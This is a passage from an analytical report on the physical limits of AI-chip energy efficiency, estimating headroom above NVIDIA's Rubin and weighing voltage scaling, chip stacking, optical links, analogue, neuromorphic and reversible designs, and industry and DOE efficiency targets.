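The bound depends heavily on N because N multiplies both terms. With every parameter at its worst case, the limit is only 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule in FP4, about 20% more than Rubin already achieves. Reducing N alone from 3,000 to 300 raises that limit tenfold. How far efficiency can rise therefore depends partly on how lean designers can make the circuit while keeping the chip useful for more than one job.

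The model may set the bound on efficiency too high, because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip and leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips. But it also excludes analogue, optical and reversible designs, which might exceed the bound.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), and cites Ho and colleagues as one source. But the central estimates from Ho and colleagues are 3.4 femtojoules in FP16 and 0.2 in FP4. Current hardware also seems to use less than 100 femtojoules per operation already. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips has a peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ dense FP4 operations per second, which works out to 71 femtojoules per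 operation.

### The headroom above Rubin

NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in dense FP16 and 35 × 10¹⁵ in dense FP4, but its specifications don't include the chip's power. Shan and colleagues' estimates imply 1,800 to 2,300 watts for the two computing dies. AgentWiki, an unofficial online reference, gives the same range for the chip. At 1,800 watts, Rubin would perform 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in FP16 and 1.9 × 10¹³ in FP4.

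The table divides the bound by these figures and converts the headroom into years of growth.

| Format and bound | Headroom | Years at 25% | Years at 40% | Years at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, one standard deviation low | 26× | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| FP16, central | 130× | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| FP16, one standard deviation high | 660× | 29 | 19 | 15 |
| FP4, central | 240× | 25 | 16 | 13 |

Efficiency has more room to improve in FP4 than in FP16 because, under the model's assumptions, a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one, while Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16.

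Even 25% a year may be too fast for FP16. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 in that format, so efficiency has grown only about 12% a year since the H100 in 2022, and all of that gain came in the first two years. NVIDIA has concentrated on shorter formats instead.

The table also assumes that growth stays steady and then stops abruptly at the limit. More likely, designers will make the easiest improvements first and growth will slow gradually. If growth starts at 25% a year and slows in proportion to the headroom left, measured on a log scale, efficiency would rise 6-fold in ten years, compared with 9.3-fold at a steady 25%. A forecast for 2036 that assumes steady growth could therefore be about 50% too high, even though the limit is decades away.

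The bound still leaves room for much more computing. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues calculate that, at that limit, the energy the world used in 2021 could power about 10³⁵ FLOP in FP16, roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4.

### What is already slowing the trend

Each move to a shorter number format brings a smaller gain in speed. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 makes the chip 4.4 times as fast, but going from 8 to 4 only doubles its speed. NVIDIA already lists a 4-bit speed for training as well as inference, and the format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

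**Moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic.** Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules, sending one bit across a chip uses 600, and reading one bit from DRAM uses about 5,000. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip uses 64 times as much energy as calculating with it, and reading it from DRAM uses over 500 times as much. Chips are usable only because they perform many operations on each number they fetch.

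Shrinking transistors doesn't much reduce the energy needed to send signals along wires, since a millimetre of wire holds about as much charge as before. Ho and colleagues found no real change in capacitance per unit length in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Katti and colleagues report that the brain's grey matter also uses far more power for communication than for computation, about 1.67 watts compared with 0.05.

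From the B200 to Rubin, memory bandwidth per watt grew much less than FP4 speed per watt. Rubin reads memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, so its bandwidth per watt is 4% to 33% higher than the B200's, depending on which power rating applies. Its FP4 speed per watt is 1.7 to 2.2 times the B200's.

### What could extend it on ordinary chips

Lowering the voltage would help most, because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.5 would halve the energy, and going to 0.2 would cut it to a twelfth. Ho and colleagues cite research in which a 16-by-16-bit multiplier used the least energy per operation near 0.2 volts. They also cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, too small a difference for complex logic to work reliably. Other researchers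 think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and the roadmap Ho and colleagues use projects 0.6.

A transistor that switched more sharply would escape this trade-off. Tunnel transistors, in which electrons pass through a barrier instead of over it, can in principle switch more sharply. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024), a draft written for the US Department of Energy, lists them as a near- to mid-term option and proposes a test facility to verify the savings from such devices.

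Stacking chips shortens the wires between them. Liu and Wong's *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* describes AMD's MI300A, already on sale, which has nine computing dies on top of four others that handle cache and communication. TSMC has also built high-bandwidth memory test structures with 12 layers and much denser connections than current products have. A more ambitious version stacks the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit one on top of the other. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC has made a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, this way, though manufacturing billions of them without defects remains difficult.

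Moving the power-supply wires to the back of the chip is closer to market but offers a smaller efficiency gain. Shilov reported in *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that TSMC planned to introduce this with its A16 process in late 2026 and add it to A14 in 2029. By TSMC's figures, A16 improves efficiency at most 1.25-fold, including gains from other changes to the process. That equals one year of progress at 25% per year.

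Optical links are already in production, but only between chips. Wccftech reports that NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch, which has optical components in the same package as the switch chip, is in full production. Liu and Wong expect similar links on GPUs soon. These links would reduce the energy used by a whole system, but not the energy used for arithmetic. OpenAI's Jalapeño rack, for instance, uses 1,020 watts per AI chip, of which 320 watts go to everything except the AI chips, so even links that used no energy would improve the rack's efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

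### Analogue, neuromorphic and reversible designs

An analogue chip can store a number as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply it by a second number, applied as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The calculation happens inside the memory, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the stored number, and a few movements of charge replace thousands of switches.

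Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that such designs could reach 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times less than current systems use. Their figure for current AI chips, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, looks too high, because the B200 needs only about 0.9 picojoules for a multiply-and-add at its rated power and peak speed. Compared with the B200, the gain would be 9- to 890-fold. Their estimate for analogue designs also covers only the devices, not the rest of the system.

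Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, often by sending signals only when something changes. Katti and colleagues compare several with the H100:

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per second per watt | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital, neuromorphic | 15 | 34 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, neuromorphic | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| HERMES (IBM) | Analogue, in memory | 2.5–9.8 | 16–63 |
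| H100 | Digital GPU | 5.7 | 3,958 |

The H100's figures assume sparsity, and its dense efficiency is half as high. But the H100 dates from 2022, and the newer Rubin reaches 7.6 to 9.7 on the same scale in dense 8-bit arithmetic, about level with HERMES at its lower precision. Loihi 2 still has a higher nominal efficiency, although an "operation" may not mean the same thing on such different machines. Matching Rubin's speed would take about 500 Loihi 2 chips.

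Katti and colleagues don't expect neuromorphic chips to join GPUs in data centres soon. Digital neuromorphic chips lack software and suitable workloads, while the cells in analogue ones vary from one to the next and drift over time. The most likely early uses for neuromorphic chips are in sensors, drones and robots. Researchers have already flown an insect-sized drone with a Loihi chip.

Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its calculation backwards, so in principle it can recover energy that would otherwise be lost as heat. These circuits waste less energy the more slowly they charge their wires, so saving energy makes them slower, and they also need extra circuitry. No major AI chip works this way. Ho and colleagues consider the approach very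 hard to implement in digital CMOS and leave it out of their bound, but they suggest that training runs beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably need something like it.

### The industry's own trend lines

Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and Wong, its chief scientist, wrote in 2024 that the company's energy-efficient performance index had risen about threefold every two years for 15 years, and that they expected the trend to continue.

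Tripling every two years is growth of 73% a year, far above any published trend in FLOP per joule, but the index combines efficiency with speed. Its unit is 1/(femtojoule × picosecond), so a chip that uses half the energy per operation and takes half the time scores four times as high. If the time per operation refers to the whole chip, a larger chip that draws more power also scores higher without being more efficient. From the V100 to the B200, FP16 efficiency rose 5.4-fold and speed rose 18-fold. Their product grew 3.7-fold every two years, although efficiency alone grew only 27% a year.

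In 2022 DIGITIMES reported that Liu said energy efficiency had improved "1X every two years", which presumably means it had doubled. Both statements could be true if the other 1.5-fold gain came from speed.

TSMC's current target is more modest. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said in May 2026 that the company aims to improve efficiency by 30% per generation and is on track (DCD, *Energy efficient compute is most important attribute for customers, TSMC claims*, 2026). If a generation takes two to three years, manufacturing alone would improve efficiency by 9% to 20% a year, depending on whether the 30% means more work per joule or less power for the same work. Chip designers would have to supply the rest of a 25% annual trend.

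Zhang also told reporters that customers want better energy efficiency more than any other improvement, as Sterling reported for Reuters. This demand should attract engineering effort, though it doesn't make the physical problems easier to solve. Huawei has proposed a "Tau Scaling Law", which focuses on moving data faster within chips. Zhang replied that the idea had existed in the industry for years, according to TrendForce.

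**The US government aims to double the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years.** The Department of Energy launched Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) in 2022 to pursue this goal. Ten doublings over 20 years would multiply efficiency by 1,024, which the department rounds to 1,000. SLAC, the national laboratory that hosts the programme's website, gives the deadline as 2040, only 18 years after the launch. A 1,000-fold gain by then would require efficiency to grow 47% a year instead of 41%.

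Kaarsberg and Shankar write that their roadmap is "not intended to serve as a forecast". It covers 55 technologies, none of which could reach the roadmap's goal alone. It measures energy per bit, per instruction and per application, so better software can contribute to the goal without any change in FLOP per joule.

From the programme's 2022 starting point, efficiency should have risen fourfold by 2026. From the H100 to Rubin, it rose 1.6-fold in FP16, which is well behind schedule. The programme is ahead of schedule, with a 5.4- to 6.9-fold rise, if each chip uses its shortest format (FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin).

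Ordinary chips at a constant precision probably can't become 1,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 207 times, and 1,000 times is almost exactly one standard deviation above that. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale, there is about a one-in-six chance that the limit is at least 1,000 times.

The programme still seems to be active. By 2024, 65 organisations had signed its pledge. SLAC (2025) published a version of the pledge that commits signatories to a new roadmap for 2025–2026 and to exploring an alliance to lead the work afterwards. EES2 (2026) scheduled another signing at Stanford University for 22 September 2026.

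### Would density run out sooner?

Density on a single layer will probably reach its practical limits first. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite has the spacing between gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which fits 26% more gates along a line. TSMC (2026) says its A13 process, announced in April, saves only 6% of the area compared with A14. Asterisk reported in 2023 that silicon gates might reach their minimum length around 2030, because heat would start to switch smaller transistors at random. Other materials could allow shorter gates. A Chinese team says it has made a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate from graphene and molybdenum disulphide, though manufacturing billions of them is a separate problem.

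If stacked layers count towards density, density could keep rising after efficiency stops improving, but heat might prevent the chip from using the extra transistors. Memory is especially sensitive to heat, and according to a 2023 article in Asterisk, even 12 layers of DRAM might be close to the limit.

The cube rule for speed and power gives a rough idea of what stacking logic could achieve. The next table assumes that total power stays fixed, every layer is identical, and a single layer runs at 0.7 volts.

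| Layers | Density | Speed of each layer | Total throughput | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 100% | 1× | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2× | 79% | 1.6× | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4× | 63% | 2.5× | 0.44 |
| 8 | 8× | 50% | 4× | 0.35 |

Since power is constant, the throughput column also shows the gain in efficiency. Eight layers would give at most half the gain expected from density, at roughly eight times the silicon cost. The lower rows are optimistic because their voltages are close to the threshold. Once the voltage can't fall any further, extra layers only add idle transistors.

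Better cooling would allow more of them to run. The B200 produces about 0.6 watts of heat per square millimetre of silicon. Rubin, with two dies near the maximum printable size, produces at least 1 watt, so the thermal limit has already risen. But cooling doesn't reduce the energy each operation uses. A better-cooled stack delivers more FLOP/s by drawing more power, and its FLOP per joule stays about the same.
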